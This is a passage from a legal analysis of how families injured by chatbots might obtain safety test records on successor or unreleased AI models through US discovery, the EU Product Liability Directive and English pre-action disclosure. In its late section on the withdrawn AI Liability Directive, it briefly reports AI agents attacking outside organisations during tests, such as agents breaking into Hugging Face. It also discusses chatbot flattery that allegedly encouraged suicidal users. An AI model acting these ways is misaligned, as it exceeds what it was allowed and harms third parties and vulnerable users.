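Records on Model B may also show what the company knew about Model A, because developers write down an old model's faults when they are trying to improve on it. A chart comparing the two models on self-harm tests is a record about Model A even if the company files it with Model B's records, so the family should be able to get it without proving that the models are similar. This is probably the family's best argument, but it wouldn't cover faults that are new in Model B, which outsiders also want to know about.

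Knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish a defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a wilful and conscious disregard for safety. Evidence that a company had a fix ready for Model B but kept offering Model A without it could help show that disregard. In *Fassett*, the claim for punitive damages survived because the family alleged that the companies went on selling the mower despite knowing its dangers. Some states make discovery on such claims harder. South Dakota, whose law applied in *Hofer*, allows it only after a judge finds clear and convincing evidence of a reasonable basis for the claim.

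The remaining issue is causation, which may be the hardest in these cases. The company will say that the user's illness, not the chatbot, caused the injury. If researchers run the same simulated conversations through both models and only Model A encourages the user's suicidal thoughts, that is some evidence that the design made a difference, but it cannot prove what caused a particular user's injury.

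### What the lawyers may see and what the jury may hear

A family can obtain a document in discovery and still be unable to show it to the jury. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, plaintiffs can't use measures taken after an injury that would have made it less likely to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies can fix a product without fear that the fix will be treated as an admission of fault. A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Companies therefore have a reason to concede feasibility, as Genie did with its interlock.

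Rule 407 limits evidence at trial, not discovery, as Francis explained when he ordered Genie to produce its records. He added that the rule didn't apply to the interlock anyway, because Genie had redesigned those lifts years before the accident. Dates would matter just as much for a chatbot. If a company introduced a better crisis response in June, the change would come after an injury in April but before one in August. If the company had finished and tested the change by March, the two sides could argue about which date counts.

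Test results are easier to use as evidence than the changes that follow them. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a test carried out after an accident is not a remedial measure. On that reasoning, a jury could hear that Model A failed a self-harm test run after the injury, even if it couldn't hear that the company fixed the problem in Model B.

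California's rule is narrower than the federal one. It bars such evidence as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Whether the family can show a jury Model B's improvements may therefore depend on the court and on which claims survive.

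### What two language models might share

A chatbot has no physical parts like nuts or fuel caps, so the parties would have to argue about what counts as a part. If the developer made Model B by fine-tuning Model A, it would struggle to argue that the two are unrelated. If it trained Model B from scratch, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6 Astra, the family would have to look for something else the models share.

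Training data is the obvious candidate, since in the example the company used Model A to write part of Model B's. The family could point to the experiments in which a model passed its traits to another through data that looked harmless. The company could reply that those traits were simple, and that nearly all large models learn from much the same web pages, so shared data would make every model similar to every other. Brann rejected a similarly broad argument when he refused to treat all accidents with vented caps as alike merely because the venting had failed. A request for the self-harm conversations that Model A wrote for Model B's training would be closer to the claim and far smaller than a request for everything Model B learned from, which would run to trillions of words.

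Reward signals, the scores that guide reinforcement learning, may be the best fit with what the lawsuits allege. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and soon afterwards said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a developer kept such a reward in a later model, a family that blames flattery could compare it to the spring that several vehicles shared. The company would answer that one reward among many has no fixed effect. OpenAI itself said that the new signal had weakened another that kept flattery in check, so a reward's effect depends on the others used with it. Developers also closely guard the details of their rewards, and a judge may want convincing expert evidence before ordering a company to reveal them.

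Memory, which lets a chatbot recall details from earlier conversations, is usually a feature of the app, and the developer can connect it to successive models. That makes it more like the nut in the New Hampshire case, and a company would struggle to resist producing records on a memory feature it had carried over unchanged. The company could fairly argue that memory does no harm by itself and that any harm depends on how each model uses the stored details, but that is also a reason to ask for tests of Model B with memory switched on.

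Crisis safeguards include software that detects signs of suicidal thinking, instructions that tell the model how to respond, and messages offering a helpline. The family can argue for discovery of Model B's safeguards even if the two models differ, because it would present those safeguards as the safer alternative that Model A should have had, and an alternative has to be different. A developer could respond that a safeguard designed for one model may not work on another. It could also say that publishing how its detection software works would help people evade it, which is a good reason for a protective order but a weaker one for refusing the request.

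The factors that Brann used for the fuel caps suit self-harm tests quite well. Both models do the same job, and the developer can test both with the same simulated conversations and often swap one for the other in the same app. Brann also looked for testimony from someone who understood the technology, which is harder for the family to get because the relevant experts mostly work for the company. One way round this is to start with small written questions to the company about whether Model B used Model A's outputs, rewards or safeguards, and then to question an engineer under oath about the answers. In both the lawnmower case and the New Hampshire case, the evidence of similarity came from statements by the company's own staff.

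### The ChatGPT product liability cases

The largest group of lawsuits over injuries linked to a chatbot is in a California state court. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve cases against OpenAI from four counties as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). OpenAI supported the move, while the parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, opposed it.

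The plaintiffs' petition describes eight of the cases in detail. Five concern deaths, including those of two minors. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT had a defective design, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that it was negligent and engaged in unfair business practices. They blame ChatGPT's flattery, human-like manner, persistent memory of intimate details, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. None of these features is obviously unique to one model, which should help anyone seeking discovery about later models. But to get the cases heard together, the lawyers stressed that all eight concerned the same version, GPT-4o, and OpenAI could cite that statement against them when they ask about newer models.

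Nobody has publicly reported a ruling in these cases on discovery of records about models after GPT-4o. Murphy's order paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned and barred discovery motions in the meantime, although the parties still had to negotiate over existing disputes. Judges in copyright suits have dealt with requests about later and unreleased models, but those suits involve different facts. When the question comes up in San Francisco, California's discovery rules will govern it rather than the Federal Rules. California lets each side seek information relevant to the "subject matter" of the case, a broader phrase than the federal "claim or defense", but a judge can still limit requests whose burden outweighs their value.

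Newer lawsuits could raise the question sooner. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) covers a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, whose parents allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her epilepsy drug. OpenAI's spokesman responded that she had used a model the company had since discontinued. According to the article, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026. If OpenAI also tells a jury that its newer models have solved the problem, it will make those models' test results relevant to its defence.

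LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents are suing over conversations that ran from January until he died in April 2026. If he was using the ordinary app, the later conversations must have been with a newer model. His family could then seek that model's records directly, without having to argue that it was similar to the earlier one. If the allegations are true, though, that model would already have caused harm.

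Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In federal court, where Rule 26 applies, OpenAI is asking a judge to dismiss suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). Families whose suits are dismissed may never reach discovery.

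The California plaintiffs could be limited in what they can ask for if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, because product liability law covers products and not services. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a court allowed product claims that focused on specific design features. If the California court instead agrees with OpenAI, the negligence claims could continue, and what the company knew and tested would still be relevant to them, but the argument about safer alternative designs would be weaker.

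### The family's request

If the family asks for "all safety records on Model B", it will probably lose, much as the Fassetts lost their request for every petrol-powered machine the company made. It should first request the comparison of the two models on self-harm tests, which a judge would very likely order the company to produce because it is evidence about Model A. The same reasoning should apply to the parts of the draft risk assessment that discuss Model A's faults or explain why the company made changes in response to them.

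It is less clear whether the family could get the transcripts of Model B's own self-harm tests. The company's use of Model A to write training data gives them a documented link between the models, but a judge would want an expert to explain why that link matters for this fault. The expert might also ask to test both models on the same conversations, much as BrassCraft wanted to test the nuts, and the company could allow this through a supervised account without handing over the weights. Requests for the weights, the full training data or the results of cybersecurity tests would almost certainly fail, because they have little to do with how Model A talked to a suicidal user.

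Even a successful request is unlikely to produce anything before the release in six weeks. Federal rules give a company thirty days to respond to a request for documents, and it can respond with objections. Genie took more than five months to respond, and Brann ruled on the lawnmower records in January 2017, about nine months after the dispute reached him. The family could ask for faster discovery, as Jane Doe did when she feared an immediate attack. But a claim for money over a past injury is just as strong after Model B's release as before it, so the release date gives a judge little reason to hurry.

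The company will also insist on a protective order, which would stop the family from telling the subscriber or the charity what it learned. The family's lawyers could ask the judge to unseal particular documents. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the son's chats under seal and the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed, as OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) acknowledges. A developer would fight much harder to keep its internal tests secret than a user's own conversations. Judges sometimes release information through their rulings. Brann left the Fassetts' papers sealed but published his opinion, which describes the four caps and much of what the company's engineer said about them.

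## What US courts have ordered about later and unreleased language models

Several judges in copyright suits have ruled on requests for records of newer models, some still in development. In these suits, authors, artists and publishers claim that a developer copied their work without permission to train its models. The cases last for years while developers keep releasing new models, so plaintiffs often ask about models that didn't exist when they sued. Most of the rulings come from magistrate judges, who handle discovery for the trial judge, and none binds other courts.

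### Orion, six weeks before release

The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in California in 2023. At a hearing on December 17, 2024, they asked for documents about language models that OpenAI was still developing, as Eslinger reports in *Authors Seek OpenAI Docs About Its Future Models In IP Case* (2024). OpenAI objected that the documents were irrelevant and burdensome to produce. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman thought discovery about such models seemed reasonable, but he told the authors to narrow their requests and negotiate with OpenAI.

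The two sides couldn't agree, so on January 13, 2025, Illman imposed the compromise OpenAI had offered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Discovery Motions* (2025) required OpenAI to open for inspection the text it had used to pre-train GPT models still in development, including the next one, code-named Orion. This applied only to models that OpenAI had finished pre-training and intended to put into production. OpenAI also had to search for copyright complaints, documents on its efforts to stop models repeating their training text, and records of its dealings with third parties, including material about models in development. Illman denied the authors' other requests about these models because they hadn't shown why OpenAI's offer was insufficient.

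OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, about six weeks later. So a US court has ordered a developer to show outsiders records of an unreleased model about as close to launch as Model B is. But Illman adopted OpenAI's offer, so he never had to decide how much to order if OpenAI refused everything. He also set no date for the inspection, and the authors may not have seen the data before the launch.

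### Llama 4 and Llama 5

The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta over its Llama models. In November 2024, while Meta was still developing Llama 4, they asked to propose new search terms about it and to receive any documents Meta had withheld because they concerned it. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in his *Discovery Order* (2024) of November 15 that Llama 4 was relevant even though it was unfinished. He refused the new search terms because the deadline for such disputes had passed, but he ordered Meta to produce any documents it had withheld because they concerned Llama 4.

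Databricks, the defendant in a similar case, later argued that this ruling meant little because Meta had never contested the point. Databricks was partly right, since Meta had told Hixson that its searches already covered every version of Llama, and he did not find that Meta had withheld anything.

Three weeks later, though, Meta did object to a request involving Llama 5. The authors had sent it requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny, and wanted the answers to cover Llama 5. Meta replied that the model was so far in the future that any answer would be speculative. In a second *Discovery Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), dated December 6, Hixson overruled the objection but let Meta answer differently for Llama 5 where the facts differed.

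In the same order, Hixson made public Meta's admission that a dataset it might use to train Llama 4 contained the text of at least one published book. Meta released Llama 4 four months later.

Hixson was stricter about requests that went beyond copying. He denied a request for documents on why Meta had kept its newest models out of the European Union, because they would be numerous and had little to do with the case. He also denied a request for documents on why Meta had stopped disclosing its training datasets. The authors suspected that Meta was hiding pirated books, but Hixson called the idea that the documents would contain damaging admissions "entirely speculative".

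### DBRX and the copying that came before training

In March 2024, authors sued Databricks and MosaicML, an AI developer that Databricks had bought the year before. They claimed that MosaicML had trained its MPT models on pirated copies of their books. A few weeks later, Databricks released a newer model, DBRX, without identifying its training data.

When the authors asked about DBRX in 2025, the companies replied that it was not in the complaints, that Databricks had trained it on different data, and that they had already handed over more than 40 terabytes of data. The authors pointed to Databricks's announcement, which described DBRX as the result of years of work that included the MPT models. They also argued that the case had never been only about MPT, because they had accused the companies of continuing to copy books. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ruled that DBRX was relevant to the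 original complaints.

On June 25, 2025, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the authors add a claim that DBRX itself infringed their rights (*Order Granting Leave to Amend*). They had waited fourteen months without a good explanation, but discovery was still open and Cisneros had already extended it to DBRX. In August he dismissed the claim because the authors had offered no facts about what Databricks had used to train the model, according to *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these suits.

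This could have left the authors stuck, because they needed the training records to support the claim and might not have been able to get the records without it. But Breyer had said that they could try again if discovery turned up supporting facts, and it did. On April 21, 2026, his *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a new version of the claim. The authors now alleged that Databricks had copied their books during DBRX's early development, though not that the books were in its final training data. Databricks argued that this was too remote from the finished model. Breyer held that the alleged copying was connected to DBRX and that he could judge the strength of the connection only on the evidence. Databricks may still win on that point. Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists a hearing for December 18, 2026, on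 both sides' requests for judgment without a trial.

### Requests that failed

Authors suing OpenAI in New York, in a case the Authors Guild helped bring, asked for discovery on more of OpenAI's models, arguing that all of them infringed. They also asked for discovery on models that Microsoft had trained itself. In December 2024, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused both requests. She limited the case to the models OpenAI had listed in a written answer, a list that ended with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

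A judicial panel then moved the California suits against OpenAI, including Tremblay's, to New York. Judge Sidney Stein told the authors to file one joint complaint covering only the models already in their cases. Their complaint also covered GPT-4.5, GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and all "successors". Stein's *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) of October 27 struck out these additions because the authors had gone beyond his instructions. He didn't decide whether the newer models infringed or whether their records were relevant. The authors still lost their claims about GPT-4.5, also known as Orion, whose training data Illman had opened to them nine months earlier.

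In December 2025, another *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) put on hold the claims of Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, over nine models from o1 to GPT-5.

Courts in California have twice refused requests for information about other training data. Neither request concerned other models, but developers are likely to cite the refusals when anyone asks about a successor model. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), authors accused the chip company of training models on a pirated collection called Books3, then asked it to search for its use of six other pirated collections. A magistrate judge refused to order the search, and Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the refusal because the authors had based their complaint on Books3.

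In the other case, the artist Sarah Andersen and others sued companies including Midjourney, which makes an image generator, over a group of public image datasets called LAION. They also asked Midjourney for all its other training data. Cisneros, who had ruled weeks earlier that DBRX was relevant, denied the request in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), because the artists had expressly limited their copyright claims to LAION. The artists expected Midjourney to argue that their works were a tiny part of its data, but Cisneros said a written question about the amount and sources of the other data would address that. She said they could ask again if they could explain why the contents mattered.

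### Why some requests succeeded

The wording of the complaints explains much of the difference. The authors suing Databricks had alleged continuing copying, while the artists suing Midjourney had tied their claims to named datasets. The authors suing NVIDIA objected that tying discovery to the complaint's wording limits it to what plaintiffs already know. This objection is serious when developers keep their training data secret. Tigar answered only that the magistrate judge had acted within her discretion, so another judge could reasonably have allowed the search.

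A vague claim about everything a company makes is also risky. In September 2025, a judge dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The family in the invented case would do best to describe the features it blames, such as flattery or memory, and allege that the company still uses them. If it sues only over "Model A", the company can cite that wording to argue that the case doesn't cover its other models.

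Whether a model had been released mattered little. Hixson included Llama 5 when Meta had barely begun work on it, while Stein struck out GPT-4V, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

Timing mattered more in a February 2026 ruling against plaintiffs suing Google. Favro, who writes for the discovery company HaystackID, reports in *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues* that the plaintiffs had asked for six more employees' files 18 days before discovery closed, although they had known about those employees for months (Favro). Late requests are a particular problem for anyone seeking information about successor models, because a developer may announce a new model when little time for discovery is left. The family should therefore ask about later models in its first set of requests.

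### From training data to safety tests

These rulings apply only partly to safety records. In a copyright case the alleged wrong is the copying, which can happen long before release, so developing an unreleased model may already have infringed an author's rights. The authors could therefore ask about Orion as a possible new violation, but the family can ask about Model B only as evidence about Model A.

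A dispute over Llama's fine-tuning data shows how closely judges can tie discovery to the claim. The data was meant to train Llama to handle requests involving intellectual property, so it was a kind of safeguard. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hixson reasoned that the data would be relevant if it contained pieces of the authors' books and probably irrelevant if it didn't. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that he ordered Meta to produce the data because the authors had shown that it might contain such pieces, but didn't require the raw data because of its size. He didn't treat the safeguard as relevant in its own right. The family has a better argument that a safeguard is itself relevant, because it can present a newer one as a safer design for Model A.

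Training data is also a different kind of record from a safety test. An expert can search the data for a particular novel and tell whether it is there, but can't read trillions of words and work out how the model will talk to a suicidal user.

Other parts of the orders are more useful to the family. OpenAI agreed to search for complaints about copyright and for records of its efforts to fix one of their causes, including for models in development. The family could ask for the same search about self-harm. The company could still argue that this search would be a greater burden, but it would be hard to claim that records of an unfinished model can't be searched.

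Hixson also ordered Meta to produce all the documents it found about its guidelines on copyrighted training material. Meta had offered only enough to show what the guidelines were. He worried that Meta could pick documents that matched its official policy and leave out those that showed departures from it. A developer with a published safety policy could do the same, so this reasoning should apply to records of how staff followed that policy when they tested Model B.

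The closest thing to safety transcripts that a developer has had to produce is a set of 20 million real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations, requested by news organisations suing OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to search the conversations itself and hand over only some. Wang ordered it to produce them all, partly because even conversations unrelated to the news could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

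*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three safeguards for users' privacy that Wang relied on: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Simulated conversations about self-harm raise much less of a privacy problem because no real user took part. The family could also borrow the argument against letting the company choose which conversations to hand over. If the family receives only those that went wrong, or only those that went well, it can't tell how often either happened. But the news organisations could establish relevance much more easily because they were asking about a product already in use.

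### Inspection rooms, secrecy labels and sealed files

An order to produce data "for inspection" lets the other side examine the data but doesn't give them a copy. Under rules the parties in Tremblay's case agreed to in 2024, the authors' lawyers and experts had to read OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. They couldn't bring recording devices or copy the data into their notes. A similar room would let the family's expert read Model B's transcripts without taking them away.

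Developers usually argue that such material is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In a US lawsuit, a judge can still order its disclosure after weighing the need for the information against the harm of disclosing it, and often does so under a protective order. Companies then label their documents by sensitivity. The strictest common label, "attorneys' eyes only", generally lets the other side's lawyers and approved experts read a document, but not the lawyers' clients. The family's lawyers might therefore be allowed to read Model B's tests when the family isn't. Companies have an incentive to overuse the label, and in July 2025, in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (Wang, 2025), Wang was considering each side's proposals on how OpenAI should use it.

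Protective orders bind journalists too. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious leader sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper obtained information about his group's donors and members through discovery. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid the newspaper to publish that information, although it could still publish the same facts if it learned them elsewhere.

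Once someone files a document with the court, the public is normally entitled to read it. In California's federal courts, a company generally needs compelling reasons to seal evidence attached to an important motion. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let Meta black out much of the material in Kadrey's case because he thought Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to keep secrets from competitors. Meta's internal messages about using a pirated library then became public. Courts still keep some details secret, as in Breyer's April 2026 order on DBRX, where black bars cover most of what Databricks allegedly did with the books.

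A company may also withhold confidential legal advice, which matters if lawyers helped to write Model B's risk assessment. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 351* (2025), Hixson checked about half of a group of Meta's documents on reducing risks and accepted Meta's redactions. But he ordered a Meta employee to answer more questions about the business reasons for a decision to stop licensing text, because "[p]utting a lawyer in a meeting does not make everything privileged". The company could withhold its lawyers' advice about Model B, but it could not withhold its engineers' findings merely because a lawyer had read them.

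Judges protect a company's code most when a competitor wants it. X Corp. and xAI claim that Apple and OpenAI illegally shut xAI's chatbot, Grok, out of the iPhone. The plaintiffs asked for OpenAI's source code to help show that Apple could have included Grok. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of January 22, because he didn't see how the code was relevant. He added that even if it were, the plaintiffs would first have to try less sensitive sources. OpenAI had already supplied technical descriptions of the relevant software and had offered to drop any argument that its code made the integration infeasible.

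Plaintiffs can sometimes get source code. OpenAI offered some to Tremblay's lawyers, and Hixson ordered Meta to produce records of changes to Llama's code. The family also isn't a competitor, but Ray's reasoning would still be a strong objection to a request for Model B's weights when the family could learn the same things from transcripts and supervised testing. The company could also copy OpenAI's tactic by conceding that a safer design for Model A was feasible, then arguing that the family no longer needs Model B's records to prove that. The family would have to answer that it also needs the records to prove what the company knew.

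Litigants don't automatically get evidence from another case. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Illman refused OpenAI's request for material from the authors' case against Meta. Sharing is easier when the same company is the defendant. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million conversations to the authors as well as the news organisations, which OpenAI opposed in its *Memorandum of Law* (OpenAI, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to produce testimony from its litigation with Elon Musk for use in the copyright suits. Another family suing over Model A might therefore get whatever the first family obtained about Model B.

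The charity and the subscriber have no lawsuit in which to request the same material. Either could ask the judge to unseal a filing, as news organisations often do, but most of what a company hands over in discovery is never filed with the court.

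## Court-ordered disclosure in the European Union and England

US discovery lets an injured person ask a company for whole categories of documents. Most courts in continental Europe have no equivalent general procedure. Each side mainly proves its case with evidence it already holds, and a judge can make the other side hand over documents only under a specific rule. In Germany those rules were narrow outside fields such as patents and competition damages, according to *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the country's recent reform.

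France has one of the more generous general rules. Under Article 145 of its code of civil procedure, anyone with a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence before a trial can ask a judge to order it. The applicant must show a plausible future dispute and ask for specific material, so the rule suits an injured person better than a subscriber who is only worried about harm.

### The new Product Liability Directive

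The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people injured by defective products a new right to evidence. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the EU market on or after that date.

The new directive defines software as a product, a point OpenAI is contesting in California. Its preamble extends this to AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive doesn't cover pure information, however, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's replies are only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided, under the older Directive of 1985, that wrong advice in a health column didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A family that blames a chatbot's flattery or memory has a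 fairly good answer to the developer's argument, because it is complaining about how the chatbot works and not about one wrong fact.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to private property and the loss of private data. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a post on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog, points out that the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or violations of personality rights. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

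Article 9 requires the judge to order the company to disclose relevant evidence when someone already claiming compensation in court has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets when setting that limit. The judge can also take measures to keep the secrets confidential during and after the case.

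The company may have to compile existing information into a new document, and the judge can require it to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. A table comparing versions of a model could be very useful to a family facing thousands of test transcripts, although the family's expert would still need some of the transcripts to check the table.

Germany's new Act goes further than Article 9 by also letting judges order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety. An injured person could therefore try to get a developer's records from a regulator that already holds them. Third parties can refuse in order to protect trade secrets. For disputed secrets, the judge can appoint an independent expert, whose findings only the other side's lawyers see at first. A&O Shearman expects people to use this procedure for source code, training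 data and development documents.

If the company doesn't disclose what the judge orders, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help claimants a great deal in chatbot cases, where causation is very hard to prove.

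However, a developer that cares more about keeping Model B's tests secret than about the money at stake in one case could withhold them, accept the presumption about Model A and pay the damages. The family would get its compensation, but nobody outside the company would learn anything about Model B from the case. A US judge can hold a company in contempt for the same refusal.

### Could a successor's records be "relevant evidence"?

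The Directive doesn't define relevance, and no court has applied Article 9 yet. Suppose a family sues over Model A, which the new rules cover, and asks for Model B's self-harm tests. Two arguments that would help the family in the United States are weaker under the Directive. What the company knew matters less because liability doesn't depend on fault, and under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists or comes out later. The family could still use Model B's results alongside other evidence that Model A was unsafe.

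Its better arguments come from the company's possible defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. For a product that the manufacturer still controls, the relevant period continues after launch. If Models A and B had the same fault, and tests on Model B revealed it while the company was still running Model A on its own computers, those tests are directly relevant to this defence.

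The Directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, unless the cause was the lack of a software update that was needed for safety and within the manufacturer's control. If the company had a working safeguard for Model B and could have added it to Model A, the records of that safeguard are relevant too.

Both arguments depend on the company raising the defence, and it could choose not to. They also vary by country. Finland plans to keep its rule that manufacturers can't use the undiscoverable-defect defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). That is good for injured Finns, but it removes one of their reasons for seeing a successor's tests.

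### People who are not hurt yet, and products that are too old

Article 9 is for people claiming compensation for damage, so the subscriber can't use it. A charity may bring a claim on behalf of injured people if national law allows it, but not on behalf of people who are only worried about harm. A company also isn't liable for a product it hasn't yet put on the market or into service. Commercial use inside the company might count as putting Model B into service, because the Directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but someone would still have to have suffered damage.

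Germany considered letting injured people request disclosure before suing. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Felix Methmann of the federation of German consumer organisations asked for such a right. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little practical need for it (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). He argued that a company that expects a disclosure order has a reason to show its evidence early, to deter hopeless claims. But a company has much less reason to volunteer damaging records, and the injured person then has to pay for a lawsuit to find out what they contain. The final Act requires a pending lawsuit for disclosure.

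The start date excludes many people who have already been hurt, because models that were on the market before December 9 stay under the 1985 Directive, which has no disclosure rule. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

With chatbots, it will be hard to tell old products from new ones. A developer could say that a new model is only an update to a chatbot it launched years ago, which might keep the model under the old law. A claimant would reply that the model is a new product, or at least a substantial modification of the old one. The Directive restarts the ten-year limit on claims when someone substantially modifies a product, which supports the claimant, but its clause on older products doesn't mention modifications.

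Many countries will also be late. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no visible progress, including Spain. Germany published its Act on October 27. Ireland, through which OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users, had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Until then, judges can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

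### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. Article 3 would have let a person ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence before suing. The person would first have had to ask the company and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to support a plausible claim.

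Even this would not have applied to an unreleased model, because the courts' power covered only high-risk AI systems "suspected of having caused damage", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the proposal's history. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen outside it. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

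The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but according to Verfassungsblog the proposal was already in trouble. A committee of the Parliament later called the proposal premature and unnecessary. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had shown "a big reluctance". Reed Smith thought that ordinary liability law and the new Product Liability Directive should be enough.

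Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, disagrees. He told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. A Verfassungsblog post describes a similar gap but argues that the proposal would probably not have closed it, because many claimants might have found even the plausibility test too hard to meet.

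Some politicians now want a law that covers what happens before release. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that includes testing and development. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, said that several members see this as a gap in the protection of European businesses (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill that gap because it excludes property and data used only for work. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the AI Act is sufficient. A new act would give outsiders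 test records only if it came with its own disclosure rule.

### England: disclosure before a claim

In England, each side in an ordinary lawsuit must disclose the documents it relies on and those that help or harm either side's case. Civil Procedure Rule 31.16 lets a court order a company to disclose some of these documents before a lawsuit starts. The applicant and the company must both be likely to be parties to the later case, and the documents must be ones the company would have to disclose in it. Early disclosure must also be desirable for dealing with the case fairly, avoiding a lawsuit or saving costs.

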